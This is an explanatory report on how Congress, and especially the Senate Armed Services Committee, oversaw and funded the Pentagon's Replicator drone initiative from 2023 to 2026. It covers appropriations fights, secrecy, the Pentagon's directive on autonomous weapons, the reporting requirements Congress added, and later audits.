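# Senate Armed Services Committee Oversight of the Replicator Drone Initiative and Its Successors

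## What Replicator was and how Congress controls defense money

Replicator was a U.S. Department of Defense initiative to give troops thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other uncrewed systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. She created no new program for it and requested no new money in the first year, so Congress had to track it through existing budget lines. Four congressional committees share control of the defense budget. One of them, the Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC), writes the annual defense policy bill, vets senior Pentagon nominees and oversees the department, but it does not appropriate money.

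### The two speeches

Hicks gave the first speech on August 28, 2023, at an industry conference in Washington. *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), the defense analyst William Greenwalt's testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes her goal of fielding attritable autonomous systems "at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" is the Pentagon's word for a system cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in use. The domains are air, land, space, and the sea, both on and below the surface. The outer deadline was August 2025, and according to one former official, only hundreds of systems had arrived by then.

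According to Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023), Hicks said China's biggest military advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." She said the United States still benefited from weapons that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", and wanted to add ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many".

If a defender has to fire a missile that costs far more than the drone it shoots down, the attacker gains financially even though the drone is lost. Spreading combat power over many small systems also leaves the enemy without a few big targets to attack. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, gives both reasons for the initiative in *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). It also asks whether the chosen systems can cover Pacific distances and cope with the weather there, which they must do for the cost advantage to matter.

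Hicks spoke again on September 6, at the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the initiative published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, explain that the first speech had grown too long, so they moved most of the detail into the second. Much of that detail was about what Replicator wasn't. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she told the audience that it was "not a new program of record", meaning a program with its own approved plan and its own lines in the budget. She also said that she was not creating a new bureaucracy and would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024, the budget year that began that October.

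Hicks gave examples of what might come: solar-powered sensor pods afloat at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead, small satellites launched in large numbers, and flocks of aircraft. The Pentagon had not yet selected any systems. Hicks and Sherman say she deliberately announced the goal first, and kept the plan from leaking so that nobody inside the department could weaken it beforehand. The announcement surprised many in Congress too. The name Replicator referred to copying a method as well as a machine. If the Pentagon could move one kind of weapon quickly from prototype to mass production, Hicks wanted it to do the same for the next.

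### How the Pentagon ran it

Hicks oversaw Replicator with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-ranking military officer. They chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met quarterly. Doug Beck chaired a working group below it that met about once a month. Beck directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office for adopting commercial technology, which Hicks called the "engine room" of the effort. DIU's staff coordinated the work by finding out which office was holding a system up and taking the problem to someone who could fix it. The military services nominated and bought the systems, although DIU later paid for the first solicitations for most of the new systems in the second batch.

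Under its charter, dated the day of the first speech, the steering group was to work on one operational gap at a time, in 18-month sprints. Each gap had to be a problem for the joint force where progress was too slow, the need would arrive within a single five-year budget plan, and commercial technology might help. Hicks left both the name Replicator and the choice of attritable autonomy as the first subject out of the charter, so most of the senior officials who cleared it agreed to the process before they knew what it was for.

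Selection began with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war with China. In *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the Defense Innovation Unit described a sequence of agreeing with the command on which missions needed help, surveying what the services already had under way, taking nominations, and judging them against a set of criteria. These steps normally take one to two years because each office waits for the previous one's memo. Hicks and Sherman say the teams ran them at the same time, often by putting everyone on one secure call. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023.

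The effect of approval varied by weapon. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table at the Defense Writers Group*, a transcript from November 2023, Hicks said her teams were looking for existing programs that had hit a barrier in manufacturing, software or requirements, or that they could speed up or enlarge. She said healthy programs would continue unchanged. A "Replicator system" was thus often a drone that a military service already wanted and that senior officials then sped up, so it is hard to say how many of the deliveries counted under Replicator happened because of it.

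The public never got a full list. By the Congressional Research Service's account, Pentagon officials have confirmed these systems by name:

- AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it
- Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones
- Performance Drone Works' C-100 drone

They also chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. The same analysts list Anduril's Dive-LD undersea vehicle and Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700 only as reported selections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Final Speech, Hicks Touts Work to Thwart China's A2/AD Strategy* adds the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle. Officials identified the other systems only by category, such as uncrewed surface vessels, citing operational security. In November 2024 the department disclosed that it had considered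 more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched Replicator 2 by memo in September 2024 to apply the same method to defending bases and troop concentrations against small drones. In August 2025 his successor, Pete Hegseth, moved Replicator 2's resources into a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

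### Who decides in Congress

Congress handles defense spending in two steps. The House and Senate armed services committees, known as the authorizers, write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy and recommends funding levels. The NDAA generally provides no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity*. The House and Senate appropriations committees, known as the appropriators, provide it in a separate bill. By Hicks and Sherman's account, authorizers in both chambers broadly liked what Hicks was trying to do. But only the appropriators could fund the drones, and she had to design the initiative around those in the Senate.

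In the summer of 2023, for example, SASC included a pilot program for financing defense suppliers in its version of the NDAA. In S. Rept. 118-81, the report on its fiscal 2024 defense bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2023) recommended $20 million for that pilot. The Pentagon had requested $99 million for its Office of Strategic Capital, partly for a loan guarantee program, but the appropriators called that funding "unexecutable" because the administration had never formally asked for the legal authority to use it. SASC's provision mattered in this case, but only once the appropriators had decided to fund it.

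Three budget procedures recur in Replicator's history. One is reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress has already appropriated from one purpose to another. The Pentagon needs the defense committees' approval to reprogram money above set thresholds. Hicks launched Replicator months after the department submitted its fiscal 2024 request, so reprogramming was one of the few ways to find money quickly.

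A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps funding near last year's levels and generally bars new programs. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for fiscal 2025, so Replicator spent most of its planned two years under continuing resolutions. Hicks, who by November 2023 was on her ninth continuing resolution as deputy secretary, estimated that the department had lost about four years of progress on modernization to such laws since around 2011.

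Reconciliation lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations bills. Congress used it in July 2025 to provide $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Without that money, the stopgap would have left Replicator short of funding that year.

SASC cannot appropriate, but it has other ways to make itself felt:

- Hearings, open or classified, where senators question Pentagon leaders and outside experts.
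- Written questions to nominees for senior Pentagon posts, who answer before the committee votes on them. Senators can hold them to those answers later.
- Provisions in the NDAA, which bind the department once the bill becomes law. Congress can use them to demand reports, restrict spending or create organizations. In the act for fiscal 2022 it set up a commission to review the Pentagon's entire budgeting process.
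- Report language, meaning directions and requests in the report that accompanies the bill. It is not statute, but the Pentagon usually follows it.
- A say on reprogramming requests, which SASC shares with the other three defense committees.

Some of these were hard to apply to Replicator. Hicks acknowledged to reporters in November 2023 that people expected a program they could track through budget line items, and said Replicator didn't work that way. A committee normally starts from a program's budget line when it wants to raise, cut or attach conditions to its funding. Replicator's purchases were spread across many lines in the services' budgets, and the list of those lines was classified. SASC presumably had to rely more than usual on what officials chose to tell it in briefings.

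### The Senate appropriators' report of July 2023

On July 27, a month before Hicks's first speech, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 27–1 to send its defense bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). In the accompanying report, the committee addressed proposals to loosen its control over the defense budget and rejected the idea that the Pentagon should be free to start programs in the middle of a budget cycle. It wrote that "blanket authority" for such new starts would "undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over taxpayers' money.

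Its main argument was that the Pentagon already had plenty of room to move money. From fiscal 2020 through 2022, the department asked to start 39 programs mid-year by reprogramming, and all four committees approved 25 of them in full. As of May 2023, it had used $2.03 billion of its $6 billion in general transfer authority for fiscal 2022. It had also used about $84 million of the $1.95 billion available over three years under a separate authority for urgent needs.

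The unused billions are hard to dispute. The approval figures are less reassuring than the Senate Appropriations Committee made them sound, since more than a third of the 39 requests failed to win full approval from all the committees, and an official with an 18-month deadline would notice that. The appropriators withheld explicit approval from only seven requests, so another seven fell short in some other way. Some of those may have been partially approved, but the armed services committees may well have blocked others.

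The committee also worried that authority to acquire weapons was spreading to too many Pentagon organizations, and it named DIU as one of them. It preferred that this authority run through each service's acquisition chief. It also warned that rapid acquisition carries risks, citing among other cases a large uncrewed submarine that the Navy had pursued as a rapid acquisition program. That project was at least $242 million over its original estimate and more than three years late, and no submarines had been delivered.

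This was report language, not law. But when Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget in March 2024, the explanatory statement in the Congressional Record (2024) gave the Senate report's language the same weight as its own, unless otherwise noted.

Hicks and Sherman call the Senate appropriators their biggest congressional challenge and say the July report made clear that Replicator would have to follow "regular order". In practice, its money would have to come from the fiscal 2023 budget, the fiscal 2024 budget once Congress passed it, or the fiscal 2025 request, with reprogramming where necessary. The services would also have to run the programs, rather than an office under the secretary of defense. Hicks and Sherman judged that the Senate would cooperate on those terms.

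The record from the time supports the former officials on the main point, though they have an interest in saying that they played by Congress's rules. The committee had objected to DIU and similar bodies acquiring weapons, and DIU ended up as coordinator. Hicks said much the same thing in November 2023, when she summed up the message from both chambers' appropriators as "Do what you can with what you have".

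Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's adviser on innovation, had proposed a single big bet in June, before the committee published anything, so the idea itself did not come from the report. Hicks also had her own reasons for leaving the services in charge. She and Sherman had studied how Robert Gates, as defense secretary, used a central task force to push surveillance aircraft into Iraq and Afghanistan, and they concluded that central control gets results fast but doesn't change the services' habits. They write that the Senate's preference "aligned anyway with our long-term goal".

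In the House, Ken Calvert, the chairman of the defense appropriations subcommittee, wanted DIU to have more money and more freedom. DIU was at the center of Replicator but mostly not the buyer, an odd arrangement that looks like a way of satisfying both chambers. Hicks's team thought they could fund Replicator this way with about $500 million in existing or reprogrammed funds in the first year and another $500 million in the fiscal 2025 request, which they still had time to write.

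## Paying for the first drones, 2023 to 2025

Hicks first publicly put Replicator's cost at $1 billion over two years in March 2024, more than six months after she announced the initiative. Before then, she said the money was already in the services' budgets, and lawmakers and drone makers repeatedly asked where it was. Congress provided roughly the amount she wanted, but the second half came less than two months before the August 2025 deadline.

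| Date | Entry | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Request to reprogram existing funds | $300 million, according to press reports | Accounts differ on whether this was separate from the March act |
| March 2024 | Fiscal 2024 appropriations act | "More than" $200 million | Became law; Hicks and Sherman say the real figure was higher |
| March 2024 | Fiscal 2025 budget request | $500 million | Congress never passed a regular appropriations act |
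| July 2025 | Reconciliation law | $500 million | Became law, for attritable autonomous systems |

### No new money

"Not all problems need new money," Hicks told the Defense News Conference in September 2023. According to C4ISRNET's *Replicator drone program does not require new money, Hicks says* (2023), she planned to pool programs that Congress had already funded, and Beck was asking the services for candidates. She expected people to doubt that an initiative without a program of record could last, and argued that attention from senior leaders would make up for not having one.

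Buying more drones sooner would probably mean cutting another account that year. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, raised this concern on October 19, 2023, at a hearing of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and innovation, which he chaired. In the transcript, published by the full committee as *Can It Work?* (2024), he says he wants Replicator to succeed but fears that munitions programs will become its "bill payers". His first reaction to Hicks's speech had been that a crash program should mass-produce missiles the military already knew it needed in the Pacific. He named the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the SM-6, among others, and complained that production of such weapons was still at minimum rates.

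The witnesses were three outside experts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called Gallagher's fear valid. He said the Pentagon would look for uncommitted money, and munitions accounts were an obvious place to find it. But when Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him to set priorities, Clark said he would accept some cuts to munitions. He said it might be worth giving up perhaps three to six missiles to get drones as a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan, because drones would present China with a new threat rather than add to the missile threat it already plans for.

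Clark's concession was small, since six missiles at a few million dollars each would have paid for very little of a $500 million effort. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, opposed taking any money from munitions. He said the Pentagon often takes money from them because it can easily adjust how many it buys, and that the resulting swings had strained manufacturers. He suggested cutting ground forces and older short-range combat aircraft instead.

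Hicks answered Gallagher privately and then publicly at her November round table with reporters. She said the Pentagon would not take money from long-range strike systems or munitions critical to a war with China. "The money is in the programs," she said, and "it is not a lot of money."

She gave an odd figure for the amount. Hicks and Sherman quote her as telling that meeting it was "about 0.5 percent" of the defense budget. In the transcripts by the Department of Defense and the Defense Writers Group (2023), which hosted the round table, she says "less than" 0.5 percent. The difference in wording matters less than the size of the figure. The fiscal 2024 defense act provided $824.5 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense, 2024*, so 0.5 percent would have been about $4.1 billion. The $500 million that Hicks sought for the year was 0.06 percent.

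Hicks's statement was true because she said "less than", but anyone who used her figure to estimate Replicator's cost could have been wrong by a factor of eight. She may have misplaced a decimal point or been thinking of all cheap autonomous systems. When a reporter asked whether the figure was for Replicator, her reply didn't make this clear: "Less than five percent, probably in this space in general". By August 2024 she was using a much better number, 0.059 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny*.

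### The complaints of December 2023

On December 12, nine leaders from technology companies met Hicks and other officials at DIU's offices in Mountain View, California. Berg's *‘Disorganized and confusing’* (2023), a Politico article based on interviews with three people who attended, quotes one executive's complaint that Replicator was "not actually associated with any dollars". The executive said that companies won't build $100 million factories without orders, because they can't promise a return to the venture capitalists who fund them. The executive also said Hicks told the meeting that funding was Congress's problem.

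Representative Ken Calvert, who led the House's defense appropriations subcommittee, told Politico that the Pentagon had to define Replicator more precisely and attach funding to it. Representative Mike Gallagher had by then received a classified briefing from Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks and thought the program was "moving in the right direction", but he still worried that it would "cannibalize" munitions.

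The article probably overstated how worried the industry was. Another technology leader at the meeting told Politico that the Pentagon would find the money and described themselves as "just not worried". Hicks and Sherman say several chief executives called Beck afterward to complain that the article was misleading. The Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research newsletter (2023) described the confusion as normal for a new and disruptive process. But Hicks and Sherman concede that stating the total cost and funding strategy earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. The executive who had complained to Politico estimated that $1 billion would solve the problem, and Hicks announced the same figure three months later.

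### The first $500 million

Hicks's team had expected to draw mainly on the fiscal 2024 budget, but Congress still hadn't passed it by that winter, so they turned to money left over from fiscal 2023. The Pentagon could move that money only by reprogramming. The team looked for what budget officials call "clean sources", accounts where spending was slower than planned and there was money to spare.

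In February 2024 the department sent Congress a classified spending plan for the first batch of drones. At about the same time it sent the four defense committees a reprogramming request to pay for most of that batch. The request was for $300 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Breaking Defense. Calvert had softened by then, and his spokesman told Defense Daily that the congressman was "generally supportive of the concept" and was working with the Pentagon to understand what it needed.

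Using clean sources would answer Gallagher's objection, provided that they didn't include munitions accounts. Hicks and Sherman insist that the department never considered taking money from one priority to pay for another, and nothing public contradicts them. But the request was classified, so outsiders can't check. A slow-spending procurement account is also what Clark had said the Pentagon would look for.

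On March 11 Hicks announced the $1 billion total, split evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025, as Inside Defense reported. Ten days later Congress released the final text of the 2024 defense appropriations bill, which included $200 million for Replicator. The president signed the bill that weekend.

Accounts conflict over how this $200 million relates to the $300 million in the reprogramming request. DiNardo (2024), in *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process*, wrote that the act supplied $200 million of the $500 million Hicks wanted and that the classified request was for the other $300 million. The Congressional Research Service also treats them as separate sums. But the day before the bill's release, Hicks described appropriation and reprogramming as alternatives. Robertson and Albon (2024), in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released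 defense spending bill*, quote her: "We need one of those two pathways to move forward."

Hicks and Sherman say the Senate's defense appropriators rescinded, or canceled, the money that the Pentagon had offered as a source, then appropriated it again for Replicator in the 2024 act. The appropriators did this without waiting for all four committees to work through the Pentagon's request. Congress and the Pentagon also agreed to publish only an approximate total, lower than the real one. Naming the budget lines would have shown which kinds of drones the military was buying.

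Hicks and Sherman's version of the mechanism is more convincing, because they were in a position to know and it fits what Hicks said at the time. DiNardo was writing two days after the signing and described the request as still pending, so later events may have made her arithmetic out of date. But Hicks and Sherman do not give the actual total. The best public estimate comes from DefenseScoop's *Senate appropriators recommend ‘full funding’ for Replicator* (2024), which reported in August that officials had secured roughly $500 million for fiscal 2024, a figure consistent with either account.

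The same act gave DIU far more money than it gave Replicator. Hicks and Sherman put DIU's share at $983 million, and DiNardo at $946 million. House appropriators had proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" for DIU to manage, and Hicks had privately considered it as a source of money for Replicator. She kept quiet about it because it was not in the president's budget. She also feared that Senate appropriators, who tended to resist funds run from the defense secretary's office, would be more likely to reject the proposal if they connected it with Replicator.

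Replicator's full cost was more than the $1 billion. Hicks approved a second batch of drones in the summer of 2024 and told the services and other sponsors to fund everything except the software themselves. She had warned reporters in November 2023 that the department would have to calculate Replicator's total value "mostly in retrospect", by adding up the systems it had helped.

### The second $500 million

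The fiscal 2025 request was the first budget Hicks's team could write with Replicator in mind. A budget document published on March 11 mistakenly showed DIU giving up $67 million so that the services could develop and buy Replicator systems. Officials deleted the passage and told DiNardo it was false.

The document's figure was the difference between a planned DIU budget of $176.3 million and the Pentagon's new request of $109.6 million. According to the officials, the $176.3 million was only what one office had argued for internally. The department's actual earlier plan was $95.2 million, so the new request was an increase of about $14 million.

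So the $67 million shouldn't be counted as Replicator funding. It may still be evidence of the bargaining inside the Pentagon, because DiNardo understood the higher figure as money DIU had wanted to receive and pass to the services for Replicator. One official declined to say whether DIU would have had a different budget without Replicator, calling that "an internal thought process". After the correction, DIU's request did not mention Replicator.

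On August 1, 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose report the previous July had worried Hicks's team, approved a fiscal 2025 defense spending bill with "full funding" for Replicator and raised the possibility of more, according to DefenseScoop. But Congress never passed a regular defense spending bill for that year, and the Pentagon operated under continuing resolutions throughout. Those resolutions may have carried over some of the increases from the March 2024 act, but they did not provide the new $500 million.

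That money came on July 4, 2025, when the president signed the reconciliation law, which includes $500 million for "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities" and for speeding up such systems. Hicks and Sherman, who had left office by then, infer from the amount and wording that this was Replicator's missing request. They are probably right, because the amount is identical and the purpose is nearly the same. Replicator's two years ended on August 28, so this money can have paid for very little that arrived on time.

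### Speed and the power of the purse

Greenwalt told the October 2023 hearing that the Pentagon takes almost eight years to decide on a new program and get money for it, then about another eleven to field the first usable units. He wanted the department to be able to start a program, sign a contract and pay for it within one budget year, as he said it did in the 1950s. The department had very little money it could shift that way, and he complained that it hadn't used a flexible fund that Congress tried to create a decade earlier.

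Gallagher wanted flexible money too, though he feared that the Pentagon would take money from munitions. Funds that the Pentagon fails to commit in time sit in the Treasury for five years and then lapse. Citing Greenwalt's work, Gallagher said the military had lost $127 billion this way over a decade, including $11 billion a few weeks before the hearing. He proposed using such money for long-range missiles and possibly for Replicator, so that the Pentagon would not have to draw on accounts still in use.

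The first argument against flexibility is that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending, as the Senate's appropriators had stressed in July 2023. Hicks and Sherman also note that the executive branch moved defense funds several times in 2019 and 2020 without congressional approval, and that later calls for more flexibility particularly irritated some appropriators. The committees had been uneasy even about Gates's surveillance task force, because its funding bypassed the normal budget process. Gates wrote that they almost always approved his requests in the end, "but it took too long".

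Replicator's funding isn't a strong argument for blanket authority. Hicks put the department's limit on moving money at about $6 billion a year, and $300 million is 5 percent of that. She lacked a quick answer from four committees and a budget passed on time. Once the appropriators had accepted the sources of the money, they put it into a bill within weeks.

The better argument for a large flexible fund is that it would have protected Replicator from the late budgets. DIU already had a version of such a fund, since it can use part of its budget for research, procurement or maintenance as needed, whereas Congress normally restricts each sum to one of these. In return, DIU promised to keep the appropriators informed. That seems a reasonable arrangement for an effort of Replicator's size, though it leaves the armed services committees with less to decide.

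### What SASC did

As one of the four defense committees, SASC should have had a say on the February 2024 reprogramming request, but neither Hicks and Sherman nor the reporters who covered the request say whether it approved, objected or hadn't yet replied. If the former officials are right that the appropriators acted without waiting for everyone, SASC's answer may not have mattered. The dispute over $200 million and $300 million is therefore also about whether the committee had any formal say over Replicator's first funding.

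The committee's work on the fiscal 2025 NDAA is no easier to interpret, because Replicator's budget lines are secret and outsiders can't add up what the committee authorized.

Representatives Gallagher and Calvert, rather than SASC's members, did most of the public questioning about where the money would come from. Senators may well have asked the same questions in private, since Pentagon officials gave dozens of briefings on Replicator to committees, members and staff.

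In April 2025, after Hicks had left, SASC chairman Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, made the clearest public statement on funding from a committee leader. He wrote in the Washington Post that Replicator had "spent $500 million so far" and that Congress should raise spending to $5 billion a year. His figure suggests that little or none of the second $500 million had arrived by halfway through the fiscal year it was meant for.

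Reconciliation then gave his committee an unusual chance to provide money itself. Under that procedure, the committees responsible for a subject draft the spending, so the two armed services committees wrote the defense part of the July 2025 law. SASC played a more direct role in providing Replicator's last $500 million than in the earlier funding from the appropriators.

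## What Congress was told about numbers, autonomy and testing

When the last of Replicator's money arrived in July 2025, the Pentagon still had not published a count of what the initiative had delivered. Members of Congress could learn more in private briefings. Hicks and Sherman say Aditi Kumar, then DIU's principal deputy director, represented the unit at dozens of them.

### What officials kept secret, and why

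Hicks wanted China to know Replicator's purpose and deadline, which she thought would help deter an attack, but not which weapons the Pentagon was buying or how it would use them. She and Sherman say Chinese and Russian spies were especially intent on stealing such details. Days after the first speech, China's state broadcaster aired a program on Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks. The two former officials took this as support for disclosing little. The program shows that Beijing was interested, but not how much the withheld details would have helped it.

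The Pentagon said little partly because it lacked a security classification guide, the document that lists which facts are secret. DIU, whose job was to bring in commercial technology, had never received the authority to classify information, so another office had to issue the guide. That office finished an interim version only in the spring of 2024, months after Hicks approved the first drones. Hicks also withheld companies' names until officials had reviewed their defenses against hackers. DIU wanted to announce more systems than the Pentagon did, to win private companies' confidence. But in Defense Daily's *DIU Official Says Replicator Timeline Remains On Track*, Kumar said that the department might never reveal some of them, and that it was briefing Congress on funding and acquisition.

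According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to DOD*, the explanatory statement for the March 2024 spending act gave Hicks 60 days to brief the House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees. She had to explain how the military would use each system and against what threats. She also had to provide the classification guidance and each system's spending and maintenance needs, by service and year, through fiscal 2029.

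The statement also required a written report within 90 days to all four defense committees, including SASC. The report was narrower than the briefing, covering only how much small-business research money had gone to similar technology, at least five examples per service of companies that had demonstrated it, and any cases where it had moved into a program of record. The March statement required Pentagon officials to brief only the appropriators on how the drones would be used in combat, though they may well have told SASC the same things in one of their many other briefings.

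In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether Congress had enough information to oversee Replicator. It reported that some members had found information hard to get. It said that if the Pentagon was not providing this information even in classified form, people might doubt that the department had properly analyzed the drones' capabilities and costs. It suggested that Congress could require reports by law or order an audit.

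Some of that complaint was probably out of date. The same document describes a Pentagon inspector general's review as ongoing, four months after the inspector general had finished it, and says briefings for members were reportedly under way. That description fits late 2023 better than 2026. Hicks and Sherman say that people who could hear all the classified details were often the quickest to support the program, and Gallagher did become more favorable after his briefing. But the people running the program briefed him, and outsiders can't check what they told him.

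Secrecy is easier to defend for the types of drone and the plans for using them than for the total cost, which Hicks and Sherman concede they might have done better to disclose earlier. None of this justifies withholding details from members and staff with security clearances, and Hicks didn't claim that it did.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on weapons that choose their own targets since 2012. It reissued that policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), seven months before Hicks announced Replicator. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can still override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that locks on to its target after launch, is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups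 of targets, that an operator has selected.

DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) explains that, with some exceptions, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before the military can field it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the Pentagon's director of operational testing as a member of the working group that advises them.

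Admiral Grady, as vice chairman, was one of the three officials who had to approve an autonomous weapon. He was also running Replicator with Hicks, which made him responsible for delivering thousands of drones by a deadline. Both duties came with his office, so holding them together was not necessarily improper.

The exceptions mostly cover defensive weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2023), they include systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and systems that protect deployed drones and ground robots. An operator must supervise these weapons, and the weapons may select only equipment, not people, as targets. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the second exception had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

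Many of the counter-drone systems in Replicator 2 would probably fall under the exception for defending bases. In Replicator 1, the Ghost-X and C-100 are surveillance drones, so they aren't weapons on their own. The Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 are loitering munitions. They need the senior review if their software picks the target, but not if an operator does, because they are then semi-autonomous.

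The software in the second batch is a harder case, because its purpose was to let different kinds of drones work together. A swarm that found and attacked targets by itself would need approval even if none of its drones would have needed it alone. But the definition of "semi-autonomous" also covers groups of targets, so if a person selected a group of ships and let the swarm divide them up, the Pentagon could argue that no senior review was required.

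The Pentagon has not said publicly whether any Replicator system went through the review, and it has said little about other weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants to restrict such weapons, noted that no system was known to have gone through the review under the 2012 version. When the group asked about this in January 2023, an official said he couldn't comment on individual weapons.

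A 2026 commentary in Defense One described growing anxiety in Congress that the directive doesn't suit the use of thousands of drones at once, and called keeping a human in the loop "a mathematical impossibility" at that scale. This partly misreads the directive, which requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment and whose definitions allow for weapons that attack without a person approving each target. The vagueness of "appropriate" is a more serious problem for Congress, because lawmakers can't easily judge from outside whether the Pentagon is complying.

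### What the armed services committees asked for

Congress required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but didn't restrict them. Under section 251 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, the secretary of defense must brief the four defense committees to explain any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, within 30 days after making it. The House-passed bill already included this requirement, as section 266. In their report on the final bill, House and Senate negotiators said they expected autonomy to become "more essential and widespread" (quoted in Vincent, 2023, *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*).

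Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA goes further by requiring an annual report to the same committees, starting by December 31, 2025, and ending in 2029. The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, with dates, and those that were rejected, are still under review or received a waiver. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex, where it would probably put anything sensitive about Replicator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*, leaders of SASC and its House counterpart negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee. SASC's leaders therefore share responsibility for section 1066, whoever first proposed it.

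Congress extended the report in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The amended text also covers waivers of legal reviews and requires the secretary to notify Congress of waivers, with the reason for each and how long it should last.

These laws leave the directive under the secretary's control. Several proposals from June 2026 would go further. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) would put design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons into law. Another Senate proposal (2026) would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require personnel to monitor deployed AI weapons consistently. In the House, Omar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* would add human command responsibility to the annual report.

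SASC's report language from July 2024 was mostly about the speed of fielding. In S. Rept. 118-188, on its fiscal 2025 bill, the committee wrote that the best defenses against drones for the joint force used autonomy, artificial intelligence and machine learning. DefenseScoop's *Senators amplify concerns about pace of fielding AI-enabled counter-drone systems* quotes it as "concerned by the obstacles" to getting such weapons from special operations forces, which were already using them in combat, to the rest of the military. The committee also worried that the services hadn't budgeted for them. It directed the acquisition chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force to brief the armed services committees by January 31, 2025, on how they would pay for these weapons and field them widely. It also wanted a briefing by February 1 on lasers and other directed-energy weapons that could defeat many drones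 at once.

Austin launched Replicator 2 two months later, with much the same purpose. Hicks and Sherman attribute his choice to his experience as a commander and his concern about cheap drones, and don't mention the committee. SASC may not have influenced that choice, but its members had already made clear they would welcome a push for more counter-drone weapons.

### Reviews and technical failures

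SASC had also asked for one outside review that touched on Replicator. In its report on the fiscal 2024 bill, written before Hicks announced the initiative, the committee told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to assess how well DIU was getting commercial technology into wide military use. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) found that DIU had set no performance goals or metrics for its new strategy and had not decided what data to collect. DIU reported that 51 percent of its completed prototypes had gone into production, but that figure covered its earlier work, through fiscal 2023. DIU agreed with GAO's recommendations.

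Replicator at least had a target number and a deadline. But GAO excluded the steering group and working group that ran it from its review, and did not compare them with its standards for good collaboration. The committee learned that Replicator's coordinator was weak at measuring its own progress, but did not learn whether Replicator was working.

The DOD Office of Inspector General announced in *Project Announcement* (2024) that it would determine how effectively DIU and the services had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. It issued its findings on September 2, 2025, five days after Replicator's deadline, in *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), whose title refers only to the first batch. The findings are classified, and the office has released no redacted version, so the public doesn't know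 whether they were favorable.

The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed public criticism later that month. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that generally favors military restraint, summarized the Journal's findings. Some systems were "unreliable", and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantity required. Some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

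Hicks had told an industry audience in August 2024 that Replicator was not like building fighter jets before the design was done. That was probably true of the Switchblade, which was already in production, but if the Journal was right, it wasn't true of every system. Two former DIU officials effectively conceded part of this before the Journal published its article. In the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel discussion on August 21, Kumar says the team deliberately bet on some new systems to give new companies a chance, knowing the systems might not pay off within two years, and that some didn't achieve everything they needed to in that time. She also says that thousands of drones were "not that helpful" to a commander without software to coordinate them. By her account, the department was still testing that software and "blowing up some boats"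 in increasingly complex trials.

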